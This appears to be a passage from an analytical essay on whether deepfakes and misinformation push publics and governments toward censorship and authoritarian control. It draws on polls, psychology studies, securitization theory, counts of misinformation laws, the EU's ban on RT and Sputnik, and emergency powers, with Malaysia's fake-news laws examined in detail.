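Four times since 2018, Pew Research Center has asked Americans much the same question. They choose between the government taking steps to restrict false information online, even if this limits freedom of information, and protecting that freedom, even if it means people can publish false information. In early 2018, 39% chose restriction and 58% chose freedom (infoDOCKET, *New Research Findings From Pew*, 2018). Support for restriction rose to 48% in the summer of 2021 (Mitchell and Walker, *More Americans now say government should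 take steps to restrict false information*, 2021). It reached 55% in 2023 and then slipped to 51% in early 2025 (Pew Research Center, *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online*, 2025).

These dates don't fit the public-led account. More than half of the 16-point rise came before ChatGPT existed, when many people were worried about false claims about COVID-19 and vaccines. Support then fell between 2023 and 2025, as synthetic media became common. Four polls can't show whether support would have fallen further without deepfakes. But if fakes are driving public demand for censorship, the early peak still needs an explanation.

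Party loyalty explains more of the change in support. Democrats' support for government restrictions dropped from 70% in 2023 to 58% in 2025. Across the four surveys, it was higher in the two years when Joe Biden was president than in the two when Donald Trump was. Republicans' views have been steadier, but their support also fell after Biden took office in 2021. People seem to consider who would impose the restrictions. In 2025, 60% of Americans favoured restrictions by technology companies, more than favoured restrictions by the government.

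Poll answers change sharply with the wording of the question. In the April 2026 poll of 1,000 registered voters, Napolitan News Service asked which worried people more, disinformation or the federal government deciding what information and news should be allowed. 63% chose the government and 32% chose disinformation. Pew's question mentions a loss of freedom in the abstract, while Napolitan's specifies that the government would make the decisions. Supporters of a new speech law could accurately cite the Pew poll, and opponents could accurately cite Napolitan's.

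Neither question mentions appeals, courts or an end date for the restrictions. Someone who chooses restriction may imagine a regulator that judges can overrule, or may not have thought about oversight by courts. These polls therefore show how many people are willing to trade some freedom for less falsehood, but they can't show how many would accept authoritarian control.

### From breakdown to a strong leader

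Most research on the demand for a strong leader has nothing to do with media. Its central concept is anomie, the perception that a society's norms and leadership are breaking down. Neerdaels, Teymoori and colleagues (2025) propose in *When Lack of Control Leads to Uncertainty* that anomie leads to support for authoritarianism in steps. People who think society is breaking down come to feel that they have no control over politics. After repeated failures to influence it, they no longer understand how politics works or what it means. Authoritarianism then appeals to them because it promises order, meaning and the guidance of a strong leader.

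Dolan (2025), in *Perceived social breakdown fuels desire for authoritarian leaders, new psychology study shows*, describes a survey of 1,504 Germans. Respondents who perceived more anomie, or social breakdown, felt more powerless and uncertain, and people with those feelings tended to hold more authoritarian views. Once the analysis accounted for the two feelings, anomie had no significant direct link to authoritarianism. The data come from 2006, so modern synthetic media could not have influenced the answers.

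Neerdaels and colleagues then tested the steps in three experiments with 846 Americans in total. In the first, some participants read about a future United States with eroding morals, ineffective leaders and little social cohesion. They felt more powerless afterwards and supported authoritarianism more. In the second, people who imagined having no influence over the government became more uncertain about politics than people who imagined having some. In the third, a description that made politics seem uncertain increased support for a strong leader who might bypass democratic principles.

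The experiments make a good case that a sense of breakdown can cause authoritarian attitudes, at least for a few minutes. They are less informative about deepfakes. The society in the first experiment suffered from moral decline and bad leaders, and a country can have plenty of both while everyone agrees on the facts. Effects also shrink as they pass along a sequence. If a change of one standard deviation at each step moved the next by 0.3, anomie would move support for authoritarianism by only

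0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

standard deviations along this route. The 0.3s are invented, but the indirect effect in the German survey was small too.

The American readers who felt less personal control after learning about AI deception may have taken something like the first step. But Jungherr and colleagues asked about control over one's own life, not influence over the government. Someone can feel helpless about algorithms and still believe their vote counts.

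Anomie has many other causes. *Our Country Needs a Strong Leader Right Now* (Sprong and colleagues, 2019) examined economic inequality using a 28-country survey of 6,112 people, an Australian survey and two small experiments. Greater inequality was associated with a stronger wish for a strong leader. The perception that society was breaking down explained much of this link, except when inequality was measured objectively across countries. Moral disagreement seems to work in a similar way. PsyPost's *Study provides first evidence of a causal link between perceived moral division* covers research by Crimston, Selvanathan and Jetten in which people who saw their society as morally divided were more likely to think it was breaking down and to support a strong leader. Some of the leaders they supported were progressive, so a wish for strong leadership is not always a wish for authoritarian rule.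 Any effect of deepfakes would come on top of these older grievances, and nobody has measured how large it is.

Karen Stenner argues that some people have a lasting predisposition to intolerance of difference, which has fairly little effect until they feel that society is under threat. *The authoritarian dynamic* (2008) identifies the most important threats as great dissension in public opinion and a general loss of confidence in political leaders. Epistemic disorder could cause both. When predisposed people feel threatened, they become more willing to restrict speech, punish offenders and exclude minorities, so in this account the two demands have the same cause.

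If Stenner is right, the average reaction to a warning could be close to zero while a minority reacts strongly. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's results are consistent with this. Their interval for the effect on support for democracy includes an average fall of up to 0.14 points, which would result if support fell by 0.7 points among a fifth of readers and didn't change among the rest. A reaction of that size in a fifth of the electorate would matter a great deal in a close election.

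Studies disagree about which people become intolerant under threat. Some find, as Stenner does, that it is people already predisposed to authoritarianism. Others find that it is libertarians, who are at the opposite end of the scale. *What Are You Afraid of?* (2022) proposes that both findings are correct because they concern different threats. During Britain's 2017 general election campaign, which two terrorist attacks interrupted, people with stronger authoritarian predispositions responded to disagreement in society and dissatisfaction with parties and leaders. Physical danger did not affect them, but it made libertarians more right-wing and illiberal.

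On this view, the effect of a deepfake should depend on what it shows. A stream of fakes that leaves people arguing about basic facts is a threat of the first type and should mainly affect people who are predisposed. A convincing fake of a bomb attack in the viewer's own city is closer to the second type, and for a few hours it might frighten even people who normally defend civil liberties.

Fear alone may not be enough to make people want authoritarian control, though. Frightened people do tend to hold more authoritarian views. PsyPost's *Fear predicts authoritarian attitudes across cultures with conservatives most affected* reports a study by Conway that used data from dozens of countries to compare an index of threats, from hunger and crime to media bias, with support for rule by a strongman, the military or experts. But surveys like this can't show whether fear causes those views. *COVID-19-related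 anxieties do not decrease support for liberal democracy* describes an experiment in Hungary and Romania, which the researchers chose because they expected fear to have the most effect there. Reminders of the pandemic made people more afraid of infectious disease but did not change their authoritarianism or nationalism. The experiment took place a year and a half into the pandemic, so fear may already have changed people's attitudes as much as it was going to.

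### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that shows people synthetic media and then measures their support for authoritarian rule. Existing studies each cover part of this. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked about support for a strong leader, but their participants read about disinformation in general. The later AI experiments described deepfakes only in words. The bridge-collapse experiment by Ahmed and colleagues measured distrust of government, which people can feel without wanting authoritarian rule. The experiment Petrova reports dealt mainly with the reputations of the politicians shown.

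A proper test would need at least four groups. The first would watch a deepfake and then learn it was fake, the second would read a warning about deepfakes without seeing any, the third would watch genuine bad news of a similar kind, and the fourth would see nothing. Comparing the first two would separate the effect of seeing a fake from the effect of being warned about fakes, and comparing the first and third would show whether the fake has any effect beyond that of bad news. Researchers would also have to measure authoritarian predispositions beforehand, or they could miss the people Stenner's theory is about.

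It would have to be large as well. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, roughly what the alarmist article achieved, each group would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570

people. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had about 600 in each. Even then, one deepfake in a survey may be a poor guide to what happens to people who spend years unsure of what they are watching.

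### When people distrust the regulator

People who ask the state to police information have to trust it at least a little. In the Swiss survey, people with more trust in politics and the media were more likely to support deepfake regulation (β = 0.07). But epistemic disorder destroys trust. If people stop believing the government along with everyone else, they have less reason to let it decide what is false, so the second link in the chain weakens the fourth.

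Partisan suspicion in the United States shows how this might work. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's control group, Republicans were much more likely than other participants to agree that politicians like them often face false accusations of spreading misinformation (4.47 against 3.34 out of 7). People who expect opponents to accuse their side of misinformation have good reason to oppose giving such accusations legal force. By April 2026, with Trump in office, Democrats were the more suspicious party. In the Napolitan poll, 72% of them worried more about the federal government deciding what to allow than about disinformation, compared with 52% of Republicans.

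Research on economic policy has found a similar conflict. Aarhus University's *When society feels like it is crumbling, people may want bold change* describes studies in the United States and Britain on support for redistributing wealth. People who felt that society was breaking down were more likely to want drastic change, including wealth taxes, but distrust reduced that support.

I doubt the trust problem is large enough to stop the chain everywhere. In the Swiss model, a one-point rise in perceived risk to the media went with 0.33 points more support for regulation, while a one-point loss of trust went with 0.09 points less support. Trust would have to fall by nearly four points on a seven-point scale to cancel a one-point rise in perceived risk. These are correlations from a single country, and the trust question covered politics and the media in general. Trust in the people who would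 run a censorship office may matter more.

The American polls are weak evidence that it does, although distrust of Trump can't explain all the results. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Democrats who wanted technology companies to restrict extremely violent content fell from 83% to 65%, which a change of president doesn't obviously explain. Americans may also have become warier of online restrictions in general.

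Distrust also affects the two demands differently. People who distrust the current government will probably not want it to censor the internet. But in Stenner's theory, losing confidence in leaders is one of the main triggers of intolerance, and research on anomie finds that people who see their leaders as failing are more drawn to a strong one. Distrust could therefore reduce support for a misinformation law while increasing support for a candidate who promises to remove the lawmakers. If that candidate won, he could take control of speech without many voters having asked for it, and his supporters might not mind because they would expect him to use it on other people. No study has followed voters through this sequence.

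People can also believe that society is breaking down without seeing it for themselves. Troester points out in *How Voter Support for Authoritarianism Is Linked to Political Anomie* that both main candidates in the 2024 American presidential election campaigned on this idea. Kamala Harris warned that fundamental freedoms were at stake, and Donald Trump promised to clear the "rot and corruption" out of Washington. A voter who had never seen a deepfake could have come to believe from either candidate that the country was falling apart.

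## How officials turn false information into a security threat

Governments that want new powers over speech usually have to explain why existing law is not enough. Some say that false information threatens the nation's survival. Securitization theory describes how officials get others to accept such a claim. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who set out the theory in 1998, argued that a problem becomes a security problem when someone with authority successfully presents it as one.

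The process begins when a speaker, usually a government, claims that something people value faces a threat to its existence. The threatened thing, which theorists call the referent object, can be a territory, an election or democracy itself. Once an audience accepts the claim, the speaker can take an extraordinary measure that the audience would have refused in normal politics.

Bradshaw, Lim and Haque (2025), in *The Global Spread of Misinformation Laws*, give Malaysia as an example. Prime Minister Najib Razak had often dismissed corruption allegations as fake news. Before the 2018 general election, his government presented fake news as a danger to the vote, friendly media outlets warned that it was surging, and parliament passed the Anti-Fake News Act. Voters removed Najib weeks later, so it is unclear whom he had persuaded.

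Securitization theorists argue that a danger may be real, but its size does not settle whether a government treats it as a matter of survival. Lies and propaganda are ancient, but *Countering misinformation in the EU* (Vériter, 2025) found no mention of disinformation in the European Union's 2003 security strategy and eleven in its 2022 successor.

Critics such as Holger Stritzel object that the original theory overstates the power of speech and neglects context. Similar warnings succeed in one country and fail in another. For example, Australia's government published a draft misinformation bill in 2023, then postponed it after a backlash over free speech. Many researchers have responded by studying "facilitating conditions", the circumstances that make an audience receptive or a measure easy to adopt. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because after a law passes, a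 researcher can nearly always find some condition that seems to have helped it pass.

### Eighty countries in thirteen years

Bradshaw and colleagues searched for misinformation laws in 177 countries and territories and found that 80 countries passed new laws or amended old ones between 2010 and 2022. Sixteen did so before 2016 and 75 did so from 2016 onward, including 11 that legislated in both periods. In 2020, 17 countries passed laws specifically about COVID-19 misinformation. The count leaves out governments that prosecuted people for false news under older laws, as Iran has done.

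The researchers sorted the laws' provisions into four types. The table adds the number of countries in each regime group in 2022, according to V-Dem, the project whose regime classification the researchers used.

| Regime type | Jail | Fines | Content control | Administrative duties | Total | Countries | Provisions per country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracies | 16 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 48 | 33 | 1.5 |
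| Electoral autocracies | 29 | 32 | 18 | 11 | 90 | 56 | 1.6 |
| Electoral democracies | 16 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 38 | 58 | 0.7 |
| Liberal democracies | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 32 | 0.3 |

Bradshaw and colleagues give only totals, which can mislead because the groups differ in size. Electoral autocracies, which hold elections that are not free and fair, have nearly twice as many provisions in total as closed autocracies, but almost the same number per country. They have nine times as many as liberal democracies in total, and about five times as many per country.

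Even the adjusted figures are rough. A law that threatens both jail and a fine counts twice. The regime types are those of 2022, so a country that passed its law as a democracy and later became an autocracy counts as an autocracy. The same penalty can also have different targets. In autocracies, jail terms and fines often apply to journalists and ordinary users, whereas in liberal democracies they mostly apply to platform executives or to people who knowingly interfere in politics for a foreign state.

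The dates fit poorly with the claim that AI drives demand for control. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a month before the data end, so generative AI can't have caused the surge, though it may be adding to it now. Chesterman (2025), in *Lawful but Awful*, used a broader definition of the relevant laws and found them in 37 states in 2016 and 102 in 2023. He names generative AI as a third source of pressure to legislate, after the political shocks of 2016 and the pandemic. By his count, growth is now steepest in Western states, although steep growth is easier from their low starting base.

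To explain the surge, Bradshaw and colleagues reviewed 57 English-language studies and coded the causes that each one identified. Some studies named several.

- Revelations about harm on social media platforms appeared in 26.
- Governments' desire to control information appeared in 25.
- Political and media elites' use of the phrase "fake news" appeared in 15.
- Western influence over security policy appeared in nine.

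These numbers show how often scholars mentioned each cause, not how much it mattered. Western influence ranked last, but some of the clearest documentary evidence supports it. Singapore's parliament cited Russian interference in the 2016 American election when it prepared its law on online falsehoods. Kyrgyzstan cited British, French and German measures, and Turkish officials have compared their rules to Germany's. Citing German law makes it somewhat easier for a government to justify censoring its critics.

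All four conditions were present worldwide at roughly the same time. They may explain why so many laws appeared after 2016, but they can't explain why 80 countries passed them and the other 97 did not.

### How the EU came to ban RT and Sputnik

The European Union shows how the process works among democracies. Vériter interviewed 20 policymakers and experts and collected more than 400 documents to trace how the EU came to ban the Russian state media outlets RT and Sputnik.

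After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Baltic states and Poland lobbied for a joint response to Russian propaganda. In 2015 the EU created the East StratCom Task Force, a small unit in its diplomatic service that debunks pro-Kremlin claims. The European Commission, the EU's executive, was reluctant at first, partly because it doubted its authority over the media. By 2018 it had joined in an action plan that set up an alert system for member states and a voluntary code for platforms. In 2020 Věra Jourová, a Commission vice-president, described the growing awareness of Kremlin propaganda as "a call to arms".

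Until Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the EU had answered Russian media without banning them. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the ban on 27 February, and many government officials first heard of it from her speech. On 1 March the Council, which represents the member governments, suspended both outlets, calling their propaganda a "significant and direct threat to the Union's public order and security".

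The bargaining took place in "confessionals", informal meetings where senior EU officials consult ambassadors in small groups. Many governments doubted that the Council had the power to ban a broadcaster, or that their own constitutions allowed it. The Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark were among the most sceptical. But they had little time. A Dutch official recalled requests that arrived in the evening and needed an answer by ten the next morning. Some governments agreed out of solidarity with the Baltic states. Another official mentioned not wanting "to be seen as Hungary", which had a reputation for blocking joint decisions.

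This sequence supports the critics who think the theory gives speech too much weight. Consent had to come from ambassadors meeting in private, and officials were still looking for a legal basis when the famous speech was given. Years of earlier warnings did matter, because they had produced the Task Force, its archive of examples and a Baltic proposal that the Commission could adopt at short notice. But without the invasion, the proposal would probably have failed.

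*Securitizing Russian Disinformation?* (Ahmad, 2025), a master's thesis, examined those warnings in seven European Parliament debates between 2014 and 2024. Members used the language of war from the start. In July 2014 one accused Russian television of waging "a total propaganda war against Ukraine", and in 2018 another said that Europe was in a hybrid war and the Kremlin was winning it. Members also complained that Russia was badly outspending Europe. One compared a Kremlin media budget of a billion euros a year with a Task Force of 17 people and one million euros.

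A minority disagreed throughout. Barbara Spinelli, on the left, said in 2018 that nobody had proved the allegations of Russian election interference, and pointed out that mainstream newspapers had spread false claims about Iraqi weapons. Jörg Meuthen, of the far-right Alternative for Germany, called "fake news" a term the establishment used to discredit unwelcome opinions. Some supporters of tougher measures also stressed press freedom, or argued that distrust of politicians had made people more open to propaganda.

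Ahmad concludes that Parliament collectively securitized Russian disinformation, but the coding probably exaggerates this. One person did all the coding, and any link between disinformation and war or attack counted as a security argument, even if the speaker asked for no exceptional measures. For example, a speech that called propaganda a weapon but recommended only better media education would have counted as a security argument.

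The ban restricts speech, but it does not clearly meet the definition of authoritarian control, because judges independent of the Council could have struck it down. RT's French branch challenged it in the EU's courts, which upheld it. Vériter reports criticism that the judges did not properly test whether the ban was proportionate, and the United Nations' expert on free expression called it unnecessary. The ban's scope is a greater worry, since the Council had extended it to 18 outlets by 2024.

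Norway shares a border with Russia and normally follows EU sanctions, but it refused to copy the EU's ban on RT and Sputnik. Its government thought a ban would violate the constitution, and its prime minister saw little evidence that the outlets had any particular effect on Norwegians. The EU and Norway were responding to the same invasion and propaganda, so their decisions must have differed because of how they judged the threat and what their laws allowed.

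RT and Sputnik are conventional news outlets, and the EU objected to who controlled them and what they broadcast. Synthetic media played no real part. The case shows how officials can treat information as a security threat, but it isn't evidence that AI makes them more likely to do so.

Since 2022 the EU has added rules that make large platforms assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections and public debate, and the AI Act has introduced labelling duties. In November 2025 the Commission presented the European Democracy Shield. Despite its military-sounding name, the plan is mostly ordinary policy, including a voluntary centre where member states can share expertise, a network of fact-checkers and support for independent media.

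### What predicts a crackdown

Misinformation laws should follow measured harm or popular demand if the public-led account is right, and a government's existing wish to control speech if the rival account is right. What political leaders say fits both accounts, since they may be responding to a real danger or looking for an excuse.

The explanation that states crack down because fake news does serious harm has the least support. *When Would a State Crack Down on Fake News?* (Neo, 2022) compared 24 countries in Asia and the Pacific to find which combinations of conditions went with a crackdown. A serious fake news problem was neither necessary nor sufficient, and crackdowns were more common in countries that fake news affected less. The states that cracked down were typically either non-democracies without media freedom that used a fairly small problem to restrict speech further, or non-democracies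 with growing economies, political turbulence and an election approaching.

A state that already controls its media may have less fake news in circulation, or fewer people free to report it. Harm could therefore measure low in a state that cracks down on fake news because of its earlier control. But this does little to support the idea that harm leads to crackdowns, because such a state would still be adding restrictions to a problem it had largely contained.

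Democracies can also overestimate the danger. According to *Elite panic and the push to regulate misinformation*, Jean-Claude Juncker, then President of the European Commission, warned around the 2019 European elections that the risk of interference had "never been higher". The Commission later reported that it had identified no widespread disinformation campaign. The preparations may have deterred one, so the absence of a campaign doesn't show whether the warning was wrong or successful.

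Public demand is harder to judge because none of these comparisons measures it well. About half the US public supports government restrictions on false information, yet Congress has passed no general law against it. The EU negotiated its ban on RT and Sputnik in private, which left little room for public demand. Chesterman also found that the first countries to legislate tended to have weaker civil liberties and lower incomes. Politicians in such countries generally have less reason to follow public opinion, so popular demand probably does not explain the early laws.

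Rhetoric alone is a poor predictor of legislation. In 2018, more than 20 political leaders used the phrase "fake news" to attack reporters or justify new laws. Donald Trump did more than anyone to spread the phrase, but other countries passed most of the laws.

There is better evidence that governments already wanted control. In *When Do Nondemocracies Legalize Online Information Control?*, Su (2025) statistically estimated what makes countries adopt restrictive internet laws sooner. Non-democracies were more likely to adopt them when street protests were growing and the government already had a strong capacity to regulate the internet. These governments were probably worried about the protests. Many also adopted the laws faster during the pandemic, which Su calls "opportunistic oppression", but protests and regulatory capacity still mattered after Su accounted for that.

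Dragomir reports in *Probing the paradox* that more than 90% of countries with anti-disinformation laws have state media that the government controls fully or partly. But almost any large group of countries would include many with such media, since 84% of the 601 state and public media outlets around the world covered in the same research lacked editorial independence. Authoritarian states were only moderately overrepresented among the countries with these laws, at just over 43%, compared with about 35% of all countries in the 2023 Democracy Index, which Dragomir used to classify them.

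Dragomir took the list of adopting countries from an earlier report by Lim and Bradshaw for CIMA, an American organization that studies media development. His figures therefore overlap heavily with those of Bradshaw and colleagues, and the two sets do not independently confirm each other.

Counting laws may also understate control in the most tightly controlled countries. *How African countries respond to fake news and hate speech* (2021) analysed 7,787 news articles about 47 African countries. Coverage of technical measures such as blocking was more common where the press was less free and the legislature weaker, while coverage of legislation was more common where the press was freer. News coverage only partly reflects what governments do, but these patterns suggest that a ruler who can switch off the internet may not bother to pass a law, and that a misinformation law can be a sign that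 people still expect the government to act legally.

Authoritarian governments also differ in the form of control they use. *Illiberal responses to “fake news” in Southeast Asia* (Cho, 2025) attributes these differences to the kind of public debate each country already has, so a wish for control doesn't determine the form that control takes.

Overall, the rival account explains the early adopters better than fear of disorder does. It has less support for democracies, because Su studied only non-democracies and both of the routes to a crackdown that Neo found were in non-democratic states. The recent Western laws, some of which respond to generative AI, could have different causes, and no study comparable to Neo's or Su's has tested this.

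### Real threats and ordinary laws

Officials who call false information a security threat are sometimes right. Russian and Iranian operatives have run covert campaigns against other countries, and a government under attack has reason not to leave these to press regulators alone. In *Elections in the Age of Information Laws*, Leaver (2026) criticizes most misinformation laws but accepts that governments often have good reason for concern. Bradshaw and colleagues acknowledge that the justifications for such laws contain a "kernel of truth", since false claims about vaccines have made people less willing to be vaccinated.

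Vériter goes further than her evidence allows when she endorses the view that hybrid threats are "nothing more than political games". One official she interviewed, from a country bordering Russia, feared in 2022 that Ukraine might not be the only target. Estonia and Latvia have large Russian-speaking populations that Moscow's broadcasters could reach directly. Their governments may have overrated the effect of propaganda on those viewers, but their fear of invasion was real.

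Security language doesn't always lead to extraordinary measures. A 2019 Danish law makes it a crime to spread disinformation that helps a foreign state influence public opinion. Dragomir found no sign that Denmark had used it against the press. In 2023 Jourová told the European Parliament that Europe could not be naive about covert foreign influence, but she proposed disclosure by lobbyists working for foreign governments, not a ban on their activities. Argentina's electoral authorities set up a WhatsApp chatbot in 2023 to answer voters' questions, a measure that required no restrictions.

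Bradshaw and colleagues treat every misinformation law as an extraordinary measure, which hides the difference between the Danish law and one that jails reporters for embarrassing a minister. Both add to the count of countries that securitized misinformation. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights provides a better test. It requires a restriction on speech to have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. A government can call disinformation an act of war and still pass this test if its measure is narrow enough.

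Ordinary legislation can also be broad, however. Zambia's 2025 cyber laws require service providers to install interception equipment, make companies store certain data in the country, and bring back criminal defamation for online speech. Nigeria passed its Cybercrimes Act in 2015 to deal with fraud and hacking, but the authorities have since used its cyberstalking provisions to arrest journalists.

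Many laws also fail to say who decides what is false. CNTI's *Most “Fake News” Legislation Risks Doing More Harm Than Good* examined 32 policies that 31 countries, 12 of them democracies, proposed or enacted between 2020 and 2023. According to Nieman Lab, 14 of the policies clearly gave the decision to the government, and the other 18 left unclear who decides, which in practice also gives the decision to the government.

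## What emergency powers have done to speech

A misinformation law normally requires a bill, a debate and a vote, but in a declared emergency a government can often write the rule itself and enforce it the next day. Past emergencies therefore offer some of the best evidence on the last step in the argument, that control escapes independent review and lasts. None of the emergencies described here began with synthetic media.

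### Declaring, reviewing and ending an emergency

About 90% of the world's constitutions contain emergency rules, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. These cover who can declare an emergency, when, and who then holds which powers. In some countries a president or cabinet can declare an emergency alone, while in others parliament has to agree. The executive may then be able to dissolve parliament, suspend basic rights, seize property or censor the media. Courts may be able to review the declaration, only the measures that follow it, or neither. An emergency can end on a fixed date, when the executive revokes it, or when parliament votes it down, but the executive's orders sometimes stay in force afterwards.

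International law also limits emergency powers, and *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the rules. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states suspend some rights in an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". A state must formally declare the emergency, notify the United Nations, and do only what the situation strictly requires. It can never suspend certain rights, such as freedom from torture and freedom of conscience, but it can lawfully restrict speech more than usual for a limited time.

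In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) judged 115 of 853 emergency declarations unlawful, about 13%. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did. Unlawful declarations were also more likely where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, perhaps because a stricter rule is easier to break.

### The ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government powers do not fully recede after a crisis. In each of the US crises he studied, mainly wars and the Great Depression, the government took on new powers and later gave up some of them. It still kept more power than it would have had without the crisis, and the next crisis started from that higher level. Higgs thought this was partly because officials and interest groups defended what they had gained, and partly because the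 public got used to measures it would once have refused.

Testing for a ratchet means comparing a government's powers after a war with what they would have been had there been no war. If those powers were already growing before the war, they could be greater afterwards without any ratchet. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the war, so single cases can only suggest whether Higgs was right.

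| Case | Trigger | Effect on speech | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Espionage Act (1917) and Sedition Act (1918) | Entry into the First World War | Up to 20 years in prison for false statements meant to hinder the military and, from 1918, for "disloyal" language | Congress repealed the 1918 additions by early 1921 but kept the 1917 Act |
| Germany's Reichstag Fire Decree (1933) | Arson at the parliament building | Suspended freedom of expression, the press and assembly | Lasted until the Nazi regime fell in 1945 |
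| India's Emergency (1975–77) | Officially "internal disturbance", soon after a court voided Indira Gandhi's election | Press censorship and mass detention of opponents | Gandhi called an election and lost it |
| US surveillance law after September 2001 | Terrorist attacks | No direct ban, but much wider collection of records and messages | Congress let some powers lapse and renewed others |
| Hungary's pandemic law (2020) | COVID-19 | Up to five years in prison for "false" or "distorted" claims | The first pandemic emergency ended in June 2020, but the offence remained |
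| Malaysia's fake-news ordinance (2021) | COVID-19 | Up to three years in prison for partly false news about COVID-19 or the emergency | Parliament annulled it in December 2021 |

The American case fits Higgs's argument best. The 1917 Act punished false statements only if the speaker intended to interfere with the military, but the socialist leader Eugene Debs received a ten-year sentence for an anti-war speech in 1918, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction. After the war, Congress removed the broadest speech offences and left the rest of the Act in place.

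The German government gave up none of its emergency powers. The Weimar constitution let parliament demand the repeal of an emergency decree, but within a month of the Reichstag Fire Decree, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws without parliament. Higgs's account, in which governments give up some of their emergency powers after a crisis, assumes that someone outside the executive can still force them to.

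India, by contrast, eventually made declaring an emergency harder than it had been before 1975. During the Emergency, parliament amended the constitution to limit judicial review of emergency declarations, but a later parliament reversed the amendment, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a comparative study. In 1978 parliament also replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" as a ground for declaring an emergency.

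Radu (2020), in *Fighting the 'Infodemic'*, cites the Patriot Act of 2001 as a law that lasted much longer than originally intended. Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015 and let the Patriot Act provision behind it lapse in 2020. But it repeatedly renewed a 2008 programme that targets foreigners abroad and also picks up Americans' messages. People who expect to be monitored may say less, even though surveillance doesn't forbid them to speak.

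### Pandemic decrees against false news

Radu counted 18 governments that used decrees or emergency legislation against false information in the first months of the pandemic. The rules varied widely. In South Africa, a statement intended to deceive people about any of a short list of COVID-19 topics carried up to six months in prison. Bolivia set a prison term of one to ten years for anyone who misinformed people or caused "uncertainty". Some governments also restricted true information. Serbia barred local institutions from releasing health information to the media without central approval, but withdrew the order within days after public criticism.

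Hungary's measure lasted longer. In March 2020 Viktor Orbán's party used its two-thirds majority to let him rule by decree and to punish false or distorted statements about the pandemic. Parliament put the speech offence in the criminal code, and it applied during certain kinds of emergency. Hungary declared further emergencies over later waves of COVID-19 and then the war in Ukraine, and each made the offence usable again. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, Hungary had been under successive and sometimes simultaneous emergencies since 2015, and the powers were often unrelated to the crisis at hand.

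### Malaysia's law that came back

Malaysia's Anti-Fake News Act took effect on 11 April 2018, less than a month before the election that removed Najib Razak. It carried up to six years in prison and a fine of up to 500,000 ringgit, then about $119,000. BenarNews' *Malaysian MPs Discard Law against Fake News* reports that rights groups saw it as an attempt to silence discussion of 1MDB, the corruption-tainted state fund Najib had founded. PCIJ (2019), a Philippine centre for investigative journalism, describes a prosecution in which the defendant pleaded guilty without a lawyer.

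The new prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, had campaigned on scrapping the law, but repealing it took his government 19 months. The lower house voted for repeal on 16 August 2018, but the Senate, which Najib's party controlled, rejected the bill on 12 September, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Dewan Negara rejects Bill to repeal Anti-Fake News Act 2018* (2018). The lower house voted for repeal again in October 2019. Malay Mail's *Dewan Negara passes repeal of Anti-Fake News Act* (2019) reports that the Senate, which could not block the bill a second time, passed it on 19 December.

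Mahathir's coalition collapsed in early 2020, and Muhyiddin Yassin became prime minister. On 12 January 2021 Malaysia entered a state of emergency over COVID-19. The government suspended parliament and elections, and critics quoted by Global Voices believed it wanted the emergency in order to stay in power. On 11 March it issued the Emergency (Essential Powers) (No. 2) Ordinance, which took effect the next day. *Malaysian Officials Defend Emergency Ordinance Outlawing Fake News* (Azmi, 2021) reports that officials called the ordinance a "short-term remedy".

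ARTICLE 19's *Malaysia* (2021), a clause-by-clause analysis by a free-expression organization, found that large parts of the ordinance repeated the repealed 2018 Act word for word. The ordinance was milder in that it covered only news about COVID-19 or the emergency and cut the maximum prison sentence for spreading fake news from six years to three. But the 2018 Act had required prosecutors to prove malice, while under the ordinance they only had to show that a wholly or partly false report was likely to cause fear or alarm.

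A police officer could order anyone holding such material to remove it within 24 hours. The recipient could ask the High Court to review the order but had to comply in the meantime. Anyone "affected" by a publication could also ask a court to order its removal, and the court did not have to hear the publisher first. If the government requested the removal and said the material threatened public order or national security, nobody could appeal. The police could also make companies decrypt and hand over users' data.

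Those government removal orders meet the definition of authoritarian control. They could be used against critics because the ordinance covered statements about the emergency itself, and the publisher could not get an independent court to reverse them. A judge had to issue each order, but could do so without hearing the publisher.

The evidence on motive is mixed. By June 2021 the police had opened at least 21 investigations, and prosecutors had charged at least two people, a housewife and a tutor, over claims about COVID-19. A government looking for a pretext might be expected to charge opposition politicians or reporters first. However, legislators wrote the original text before the pandemic, during a corruption scandal. The virus may have made the government more eager to use these powers, but it can't explain why legislators drafted them.

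Ending the ordinance was also messy. Free Malaysia Today's *All emergency ordinances revoked on July 21, no emergency extension* (2021) reports that the law minister told parliament on 26 July 2021 that the government had revoked all the emergency ordinances five days earlier. The king said he had not consented. The emergency expired on 1 August, but Malay Mail's *Annulment of Emergency Ordinances unanimously passed in Dewan Rakyat* (2021) reports that a new minister said in October that the ordinances would still apply until February 2022. Both houses had to vote to end them sooner. The lower house did so on 25 October and the Senate on 8 December, so the fake-news rule outlasted the emergency by four months.

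Parliament had now removed the same kind of law twice, which we would not expect if such powers only ever grew. But repeal changed less than it might have, because the next government could reuse the finished draft and prosecutors still had an older statute with much the same reach. Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 makes it a crime to send false or offensive messages with intent to annoy or harass someone. In July 2021, while the ordinance was in force, prosecutors used section 233 to charge the activist Heidy Quah over a 2020 Facebook post that alleged mistreatment of detained refugees.

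### Emergencies and democratic decline

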